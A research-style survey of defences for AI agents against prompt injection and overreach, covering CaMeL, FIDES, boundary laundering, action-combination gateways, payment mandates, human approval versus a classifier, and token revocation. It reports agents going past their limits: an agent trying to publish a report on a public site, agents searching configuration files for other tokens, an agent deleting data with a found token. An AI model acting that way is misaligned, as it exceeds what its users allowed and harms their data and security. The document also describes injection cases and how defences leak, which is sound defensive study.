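CaMeL extends Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern, which gives the tools to one model and the untrusted text to another. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw that DeepMind researchers found in that pattern. For example, a user might ask an agent to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. Malicious text in the notes can't make the first model call a different tool, but it can make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The agent then follows its original plan and sends the document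 to the attacker.

If the clerk asked a CaMeL version of the invoice assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, it would work like this:

1. **Plan.** A planning model sees the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, compares the amount with the purchase order and makes the payment if they match.
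2. **Extract.** An interpreter runs the program. To get the account number, it gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only a value.
3. **Label.** The interpreter labels each value with where it came from ("Sources") and who may read it ("Readers"). Anything computed from that value inherits the restrictions.
4. **Check.** Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

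The first two steps stop the email from adding actions to the plan. The last two deal with false data. For instance, a policy could require the account number to come from the company's supplier records. If the number came from an email, the system would reject it or ask the clerk about it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the general theory for a similar Microsoft system called FIDES. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data and using them to decide where the data may go. One label records integrity, or whether the data came from a trusted source. Another records confidentiality, which can be a set of permitted readers. If the assistant computes a value v from x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

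Readers(v) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y)

A policy can then allow an email only if every recipient belongs to Readers(v). The assistant could quote a supplier's contract to that supplier, but it couldn't send the supplier a comparison with a rival's prices, because the supplier isn't a permitted reader of the rival's contract.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets its planner see tool results as it goes, hiding only data that would restrict what the planner may do next. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with policy checks on, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, every planner they tested, including FIDES, let attacks through.

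### Instructions passed between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can be lost when one agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The applicant database contained text asking for the data to be sent to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the orchestrating agent both treated this text as data. But the orchestrating agent then included the summary in its written instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added an email to the outside address.

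Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, if agents can pass on whatever they receive, any hierarchy of two or more agents with a source of untrusted data is vulnerable to it, even when each agent is secure on its own. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Labels travel with the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool returned. Narrower tokens do not protect against text from a manipulated sub-agent in this way.

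Tests of the remedy, multi-CaMeL, used a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The proof and the tests cover only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from one parent, so extending them to agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need further work.

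### Blocked attacks and unfinished tasks

CaMeL resists attacks very well, but its performance on ordinary work varies enormously between tests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a full run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, using an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on the banking tasks alone, first with its policy checks off and then with them on. Peters-Gill and colleagues left the policies off throughout, so their results reflect only the separation of planning from untrusted data.

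| Test | Policy checks | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | Not specified | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, several agents, GPT-4.1 | Off | 0.5% | 38%, against 78% without CaMeL |
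| Peters-Gill and colleagues, several agents, GPT-5.5 | Off | 0% | 73%, against 87% without CaMeL |

Part of the loss arises because a CaMeL agent plans before seeing any data. If an email reveals that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. Stronger models seem to write better programs, which would explain the smaller loss with GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL increased that loss by another seven percentage points.

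A low attack rate can also be misleading when an agent does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL, running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, blocked the attack but left the user's task undone. In 4,706 of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls. It usually retrieved some information and stopped before an attack could matter.

In the banking test, the policy checks themselves stopped only the last few attacks and roughly halved the useful work, which seems a large loss for a small gain. Garby and colleagues explain that few attacks were left to stop because, in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack requires an action that the user's task would never include, so planning in advance generally defeats it. A real attacker would concentrate on the other 47. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL, though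 they warn that stronger attacks might still succeed. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how much protection CaMeL would add to a strong model facing a determined attacker.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens (here, units of text that a model processes) as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. Planning once uses far fewer tokens, but a plan made without seeing the screen has to account in advance for what will appear on it.

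### Leaks in the tracking, and the dictated payment

Labels protect data only if the interpreter propagates them correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter doesn't. Suppose a program marks an account "rich" and then removes the mark unless the secret balance is above a threshold. The interpreter labels only what it executes, so when the program skips the removal, the mark stays labeled public even though it reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter, so repeated refusals can leak a secret bit by bit.

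Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, and gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted or secret data can't influence protected results except where a program explicitly allows it. Their agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary banking runs with GPT-5.2, compared with 32 for CaMeL with its policies off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models.

Those two runs involved the same pairing. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's evaluation was the same case, which CaMeL is not designed to prevent. The agent did what the user asked, using data from the source the user named. Strict tracking would block the payment, but it would also block payment of legitimate bills.

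The forged invoice poses the same problem. The policy that takes account numbers from supplier records avoids it for existing suppliers, but a new supplier has no record yet. People must also write and maintain such policies, as CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Willison is otherwise enthusiastic about CaMeL, but he doubts that ordinary users can do this. He says that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully worked out AWS's permission system.

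Some rules also cannot be expressed as a check on a single call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before its agent finishes. CaMeL's policies cannot enforce this rule because they receive only the current call and the history of its data. CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a map of its possible paths and checks the rule on every path before any tool runs. If the rule fails, the planner gets the path that breaks it and can try to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

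### How *Bounded Agents* keeps a session history

CaMeLoT needs a complete program to inspect. Many agents choose one action at a time, and for them Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a gateway that remembers what the agent has already done. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which the model can't alter. The gateway gives each agent a scope:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X is a set of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. If X contains the pair "read" and "send externally", an agent can't read a file and send an outside email in the same session, in either order.

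When one agent delegates to another, the gateway merges the scope it is passing on with the scope of the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When an orchestrating agent delegates to a sub-agent, the merged scope keeps only the permissions found in both scopes, but it keeps the prohibitions from either. Suppose the orchestrating agent may read, pay and send mail, but may not read and send in the same session. The finance sub-agent's role allows only reading and paying, and prohibits combining a payment with a change to a supplier's details, in either order. The merged scope allows reading and paying and keeps both bans, though the ban on reading and sending has no effect because the sub-agent can't send mail.

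Banning pairs of action types misses some indirect routes. An agent might read a confidential file, copy it into another document and then send that document to a colleague's address, without using the "send externally" type. To block such routes, the gateway can also ban ordered sequences of three or more types. Muruaga calls this mechanism composition closure, and proves that it prevents every prohibited outcome if, for each one, X includes at least one pair that the outcome requires. This works because the gateway refuses whichever action would complete the pair. The proof assumes that the gateway handles requests one at a time, so two sub-agents can't each take half of a banned pair at the same moment.

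The gateway's other checks include budgets, approval for high-impact actions, and "intent binding", which compares each action with a purpose declared at the start of the session.

### The *Bounded Agents* evaluation

Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 instances drawn from three public benchmarks, simulated delegation chains and attacks of his own design. Some instances overlap because two of the tests use the same AgentDojo tasks. In the most demanding test, he assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. He inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call in 609 pairings of task and attack.

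| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the type of work | 0% | Banned combinations |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% | Intent binding |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% | Intent binding |

Only the first row is strong evidence for limiting combinations. The other improvements came mostly from checking whether each action fitted the declared purpose, which limits individual actions. The gateway also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in InjecAgent, another benchmark.

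Muruaga measured the effect on task completion in 949 AgentDojo pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the gateway refused everything that needed approval, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer user tasks. The drop was 8.6 points when the test simulated a person granting approval wherever that was the only obstacle. Completion of banking tasks fell more than the average, from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

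He also compared the gateway with Progent, which applies programmable rules to tool calls. With hand-written rules, Progent also allowed no successful attacks and completed about as many tasks. So AgentDojo doesn't show that a company needs a list of banned combinations, since careful rules for individual tools did equally well. Combinations may still be easier to specify, as Muruaga needed between three and nine banned pairs for each type of work, plus up to eight longer sequences.

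### Missing pairs and broad action types

The proof depends on a complete list of banned combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. In AgentDojo, four deletions succeeded because the list did not ban deleting after reading.

He replies that incompleteness is a fault in the policy that a company can measure and correct. Its security team lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, derives at least one banned combination for each, and calculates the share of outcomes that these bans cover. But this score doesn't account for outcomes that nobody listed. The office tasks that included the four successful deletions had a coverage score of 100%.

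Another 14 attacks succeeded because the gateway distinguishes only broad types of action. Twelve created a false calendar entry while the user's task also involved a "write" action, and two changed a scheduled payment while the user's task also called for a change. In a third benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the test had classified tools for exporting data as "write" instead of "send externally". Muruaga says that correct labels would have stopped those 60, and that finer types give tighter control in general. However, finer types also give the security team more pairs to consider. The office tasks use 32 tools in eight types, which makes 28 possible pairs, but if every tool had its own type there would be 496.

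Finer action types wouldn't separate a permitted email from a leak when both use the same tool. Siu and colleagues argue that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on its context, so a uniform rule either blocks useful work or misses attacks. CaMeL's labels can distinguish a supplier who may read a document from one who may not. Muruaga considers tracking individual values infeasible for agents whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and offers action types as a coarse substitute. CaMeL and FIDES show that such tracking is possible, although in CaMeL's results it can reduce an agent's usefulness more than Muruaga's gateway did.

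### Separate sessions and single actions

The gateway starts each session with an empty history, so an agent could read a confidential file in one session, keep the contents in its memory, and send them out in the next. Muruaga tested an attack split across sessions, and the gateway allowed it, as he had predicted. He lists this as a limitation and leaves keeping a history across sessions to future work. Meta's rule has a similar gap because it also applies within a session. Starting a new session removes untrusted text from the model's context but not from any notes the agent has saved.

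Tracking an agent's history for longer would make the bans more restrictive. An assistant that had once read a confidential file could never write to an outsider again unless someone cleared the record or the system could determine that the new message was unrelated to the file. CaMeL's labels could help with that check if they stayed attached to whatever the agent saved.

A single action can cause harm without any suspicious combination of powers. Even with a complete list of banned pairs, 60.4% of attacks succeeded in InjecAgent's 510 cases of direct harm, such as an unwanted action on a user's account. Muruaga says his design isn't meant to control these single actions within an agent's scope, and that the services themselves should check details such as the payee and the amount.

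A security team could try to cover such cases by pairing every dangerous action with "read", but agents read something before they do almost anything else. A ban on deleting after reading would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent had read a file to find the token. It would also block nearly every other deletion, and a ban on paying after reading would make the invoice assistant useless. Muruaga's system allows a declared purpose to lift a banned pair when the task needs both actions, as paying invoices does. Once the company lifts that ban, the gateway's list of pairs no longer stops the assistant from paying a forged invoice.

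## The case for limiting effects: spending caps, approvals and undo

A limit at the payment service could still stop that payment. Suppose the service pays only accounts on file, refuses anything above $1,000 without a manager's approval, and keeps a running total of payments. Those rules hold whatever the assistant has read and however it combines its tools. People who favour limits on effects argue that nobody can list everything an agent might try, but a company can decide which outcomes to forbid and block them in the system where they would happen.

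Recent incidents support the first half of that argument. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), which reviews several cases in summer 2026 of models escaping their test environments, points out that an agent can cause trouble just by pursuing a legitimate goal in a way nobody anticipated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a smaller case inside the company. After Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked the attempt. A rule against company data leaving the network would have covered that site and any other Claude might have picked, which a rule about the internal drive would not.

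OpenAI advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In one of its examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may follow those instructions and write a harmful change. But it is only authorized to propose changes, and the repository's rules block unsafe ones, so the change doesn't reach production.

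The invoice agent that renews a lapsing subscription is harder to limit, because a payment service that checks only the vendor and amount will approve the renewal if both are acceptable. OpenAI recommends letting routine invoices through and sending new commitments to a person, but that works only if the system enforcing the limit has information about what the payment is for.

### What a payment mandate contains

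Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to supply that information through signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent can complete a purchase later. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a longer process for when the user is away:

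1. The shopping agent drafts open mandates containing the user's limits and the agent's own public key.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the drafts to the user. If the user approves, either the user's key or the agent provider's key signs them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so neither works for a different one.
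5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.

All these checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to handle its messages.

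The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can restrict the payee, the payment method, the date, the size of each payment and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. A budget caps the total. If an agent has already made payments a₁ to aₙ₋₁ under a mandate with budget B, the next payment aₙ passes only if:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B

A limit on total spending closes the gap left by a cap on single payments, but only if the company checking the mandate keeps track of earlier payments. In the published example, the open mandate allows up to $200 to one merchant for one hour, and the agent signs a $199 purchase 13 seconds later.

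An invoice assistant with a similar mandate could pay listed suppliers up to a monthly total. The payment mandate wouldn't stop the subscription renewal, because the vendor is on the list. The checkout mandate might, since nobody authorised a new subscription. But the merchant checks that mandate, and a merchant that wants the renewal has little reason to be strict. The signed records could count against the merchant in a dispute, although AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others.

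### Tokens restricted by seller, amount and time

Payment companies also offer a simpler kind of limit. Stripe lets an agent with access to a buyer's stored payment method issue a "shared payment token" to one seller. The token never contains the card number, and it can have a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* expires 24 hours after it is created and records how much the seller has already taken. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), where each token is also limited to one checkout session.

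These restrictions do more to protect the buyer from the seller than from the agent. The agent's side sets the maximum, so a manipulated agent could issue a token with a limit high enough for whatever it had decided to buy, unless ordinary code around the model prevents it. AP2 at least requires the user to approve the limits on a screen that the model doesn't control.

Mastercard's "agentic tokens" allow controls on individual transactions. The company also offers merchants data about what the consumer intended, including the cart, the spending limits and how long they are valid. Card companies, banks and merchants don't routinely exchange such information yet, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has released a draft framework to change this and asked for comments. McConvey's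 *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported in September that the three companies are also trying to make their agent payment protocols work together.

Much of this is still at an early stage. Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026. When Aviv, Gandh and colleagues set out to test it that summer for *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own. FARIGATE, which sells software that checks AP2 mandates, says the protocol has since gone to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, and expects a version 0.3. Lago, whose billing software accepts Stripe's tokens, says they are in public preview.

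### Flaws in the payment limits

Jiang and colleagues modelled four payment protocols in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a security property holds in every run of a model or to find a run that breaks it. They found 40 previously undocumented flaws, including ten in AP2 and five in ACP. In one, AP2's sample code checks merchants against the list of allowed payees by ID, but if an ID is blank it compares names and websites instead, so a different merchant with the same details could pass as the approved one. AP2's example of a payee list gives a name and website but no ID. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the flaws are vulnerabilities in working payment systems, and they found a small change to the rules that removes each one.

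*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 flaws in AP2 and attributes three of them to the specification, including a failure to enforce payee limits. The payee claim seems overstated, because the specification does require a check of the payee against the list of allowed payees. But the specification is unclear about units. It defines the range for a single payment in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it doesn't state a unit for the budget. A program that mistook dollars for cents would be wrong by a factor of 100.

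Better code and clearer rules could fix all of this. A more basic objection is that mandates control what an agent executes but not how it decides. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) raised this objection to the first version of AP2, and Aviv and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the second. Misleading text in a product catalogue or a tool's reply can shape a purchase before anyone signs for it, and the signatures will still be valid.

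Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high severity, assuming no defences beyond the protocol itself. Each rating averages a standard severity score with a score for agent traits such as autonomy and tool use, so it depends on some fine judgments. Manipulation before signing scored 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for high severity. Lowering the score for one of its ten agent traits by half a point would have made it medium.

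This objection weakens the case for limiting effects less than it seems to. If a mandate allows $200 at one merchant, a manipulated agent can waste at most $200 there. The bigger danger is that manipulation could change the limits, because the shopping agent drafts the open mandate. The main protection is then the user noticing a wrong name or number on the trusted surface.

### Whether people catch harmful requests

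Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to approval requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026, they were accepting 97%. Many users had also chosen to see fewer requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

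A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would also accept 97%. To find out whether people notice the bad ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text was different.)

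The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

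Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't typical users. None of their own work was at stake, and they might have looked harder if it had been. But they knew they were in a study, which probably made them more careful. Even if ordinary users caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

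The classifier isn't a firm limit either. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI treats a reviewing model as only advisory, so a company following its guide would also want a fixed limit at the affected system.

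### Fewer and clearer requests

Defenders of human approval reply that these experiments test a bad version of it. Claude Code could ask for dozens of decisions a day, often about commands whose consequences aren't obvious. OpenAI recommends asking only about effects above a sensible threshold, and showing the reviewer the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data or money would go. A request to pay a familiar vendor looks routine, but the clerk would be more likely to question it if it showed that the payment would commit the company to another year's contract.

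Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people do engage when asked about the work as a whole. But someone might reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which doesn't show they would spot a dangerous step.

The falling catch rate also suggests that fewer requests would help. But testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests, so most of the improvement would have to come from clearer requests. Neither company reports testing whether clearer requests help.

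Approval seems better suited to invoices than to shell commands. A manager who sees three unusual payments a month has time to look up or phone the vendor and check the account number against records that the agent can't edit, but a developer who has to approve 50 commands in a morning can do little more than read them.

### Delayed deletion, version history and backups

If someone can reverse an agent's action, a company can reasonably let the agent take it without asking first. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside a project folder without running the classifier, partly because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. But version control can't restore work that nobody has saved to it, so the classifier receives information about whether any such work exists before it evaluates a command that might discard it.

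Railway now applies the same idea to databases by holding volumes for 48 hours after any request to delete them. It also lets users collect changes, review the differences and apply them together. Abdelwahab describes the general aim as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

Delaying a deletion helps only if somebody notices in time and the agent's credentials don't let it shorten the delay. Backups have a similar weakness, as PocketOS found when its backups seemed to vanish along with the volume. A backup reliably protects against an agent only if it is stored where the agent's credentials don't work.

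Many of the effects that matter most have no equivalent of a deleted-items folder:

| Effect | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file | Restore an earlier version | Decisions people made using the wrong version |
| Deleted database | Cancel the deletion or restore a separate backup | Lost service, and any data newer than the backup |
| Settled payment | Ask for a refund or open a dispute | The loss, if the recipient has moved the money or refuses |
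| Sent email | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient learned or did |
| Disclosed data | None, though the company can replace exposed passwords | The copy |

Requiring approval for each outgoing message doesn't prevent disclosure either, because data can leave by other routes. Only restricting what the agent can read or where it can send data firmly limits disclosure, so a company that relies on effect limits still needs to keep the agent's data access narrow.

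Making payments reversible has a drawback too, because undoing a payment for one party can cause a loss for another. Jiang and colleagues give an example from x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online resources. One of its payment schemes allows a seller to deliver as soon as a payment appears on a blockchain, before the network has confirmed it. If the network then drops the payment, the buyer has the goods without having paid for them.

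### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

When an agent starts causing harm, a company has to both stop the program and revoke its tokens, because neither is enough alone. Suppose the invoice assistant begins paying bills twice. Shutting it down stops it from making new requests, but a token it has already passed to a finance sub-agent still works, and a payment it has scheduled for Friday will still go out. If the company only revokes the payment token, the assistant can still send mail and change files.

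A running agent that loses a credential may look for another. Anthropic describes an agent that ran into an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, and PocketOS's agent used a token it had found after a similar failure. It therefore seems safer to stop a malfunctioning agent first and revoke its tokens immediately afterwards, but if a token has been stolen, revocation has to come first because the thief can use the token without the agent.

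OpenAI says that suspending an agent should block new credentials, end its tasks and sessions, and alert the services that accept its tokens. The company should then check that work the agent delegated has stopped. A credential broker can refuse new tokens immediately, but it can't recall those it has already issued. OpenAI also recommends that companies practise their response, including a drill in which an agent tries to transfer sensitive data, before giving agents broad autonomy.

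Spending limits reduce the possible loss while tokens are still being revoked. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to complete its task, and Stripe's tokens have an expiry time and a maximum amount. If the only payment token still active has a maximum of $500, a late revocation can cost the company at most $500 in payments. The loss from the mailbox token has no comparable limit, since a few minutes of access may be enough to copy years of correspondence.

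## Who may set an agent's limits: the user, the employer or the service

The clerk, the company and the payment service could each cap what the invoice assistant spends or refuse to let it connect at all. The clerk approved the connection, the company owns the money, and the payment service runs the computers that move it. Whose permission counts matters mainly when they disagree, because the edge of the security domain then depends on who can overrule whom. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been contesting this question in an American lawsuit for more than a year, over an agent that shoppers allow but Amazon refuses.

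### Consent from the user

The user's claim to set the limits rests on the access the user already has. A clerk who may open the mailbox and pay suppliers by hand is doing the same work with a different tool when using an agent, and the clerk usually knows what the task is when the employer and the service don't. If services could veto tools, people could reach their own records only with software that each service approved. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which introduces a court brief that the institute filed with the ACLU, warns that Amazon's reading of computer-crime law would also harm journalism and research in the public interest.

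The OAuth consent screen only partly reflects this view. The service decides which scopes to offer, and an application normally has to register with the service before any user sees the screen. A service that objects to an application can cut it off for everyone, as Salesforce did with Drift. But an agent that works through a person's browser doesn't need to register. It uses pages the person has already logged in to, so it may look like an ordinary customer to the service.

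Users can also grant access to other people's information. The clerk's mailbox contains suppliers' prices and customers' complaints, but the suppliers and customers never saw the consent screen. When a Vercel employee clicked "Allow All", much of the risk fell on Vercel's customers.

### Consent from the employer

The employer has a claim to set the agent's limits because it has duties to the people whose data it holds, pays for a breach, and lends employees access to do their jobs. On this view, an employee can't pass that access to an outside program without asking, any more than they could lend a stranger the office keys. An administrator can also review a vendor once for everybody and disconnect it everywhere when something goes wrong.

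Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 both let administrators enforce limits on the applications employees connect. In Workspace, an administrator can trust an application, limit it to certain Google data, or block it. A separate setting for applications nobody has reviewed can let employees connect them freely, use them only for signing in, or block them entirely.

Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of permission. With a delegated permission, the application acts for a signed-in user and can't do more than that user could. With an application permission, it acts on its own, possibly across every mailbox in the company, so an administrator has to approve it. Administrators can also stop employees from approving delegated permissions, or let them approve only low-risk ones for applications from verified publishers. An employee who wants anything else sends a request to a reviewer.

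An administrator can consent once for the whole company, after which employees see no consent screen. This is convenient, but a single careless approval can expose far more than one employee's mailbox.

These controls also apply to whole applications, so they treat a run that pays a forged invoice the same as one that pays an approved invoice. They also miss some agents. An allowlist wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent from using a key it found in a file, and it doesn't stop an agent that operates an employee's logged-in browser unless the company also controls what people install. Strict rules may push employees towards agents that the controls miss, which is why Anthropic's deputy security chief advised against simply refusing requests.

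### Letting the company's login system decide

Companies often connect an agent to dozens of applications, each with its own consent screen, and the administrator of one can't see what employees approved in another. Enterprise-managed authorization moves these decisions to the company's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to everything. Okta calls its version Cross App Access. The underlying mechanism is the identity assertion grant, an extension of OAuth. For the invoice assistant, it would work like this:

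1. **Login.** The clerk signs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who the clerk is.
2. **Request.** The assistant sends that statement back and asks for a grant addressed to one other application, such as the company's file store.
3. **Policy.** The identity provider checks whether the company allows this assistant to reach the file store for this clerk, and with which scopes. If so, it issues a short-lived signed grant.
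4. **Token.** The assistant presents the grant to the file store's own authorization server, which checks the signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

The file store still has final control over access, because it determines which identity providers to trust and can issue narrower scopes than the assistant requests. The company can see and remove connections in one place. The design also discourages refresh tokens, since the assistant can request another grant instead, and that should leave fewer long-lived credentials to steal from a vendor like Drift. But removing a connection only prevents new grants and does not revoke access tokens already issued.

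The clerk has the smallest part. Signing in doesn't amount to approving each connection, and the grant carries no description of the clerk's task.

The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the grant as a draft in 2025, and MCP added it that November as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It works only if the identity provider, the agent's software and the other application all support it. A business may be able to arrange that with its regular suppliers. A person shopping from home has no employer to set the policy, and the shop has no reason to trust an outside identity provider.

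### Refusal by the service

Services argue that users and employers are giving agents permission to use computers that belong to someone else. A payment service, for example, carries the traffic and may have to cover fraud losses. Services can also detect attacks that no single customer could recognise, as when Salesforce noticed unusual activity in Klue's connections. A customer who is happy with an agent cannot know whether it is misbehaving in many other accounts.

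An Amazon spokesperson said that applications offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about taking part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). She compared this to the relationship between food delivery apps and restaurants. The comparison only partly fits, because a delivery app places orders through its own arrangement with the restaurant, while a shopping agent in a browser uses the customer's account, which is closer to a friend ordering at the counter with your loyalty card.

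Services also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity replied, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Both motives could be real. A service uses the same block against a dangerous agent as against a rival, and outsiders often won't be able to tell which it is keeping out.

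### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise such products. Perplexity declined to send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

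Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to evade it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer formally demanded that Perplexity stop and accused it of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued days later. Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying" in a blog post (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*).

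The suit relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Customers had clearly agreed to the Assistant's access, but the parties disputed whether that was enough once Amazon had refused it.

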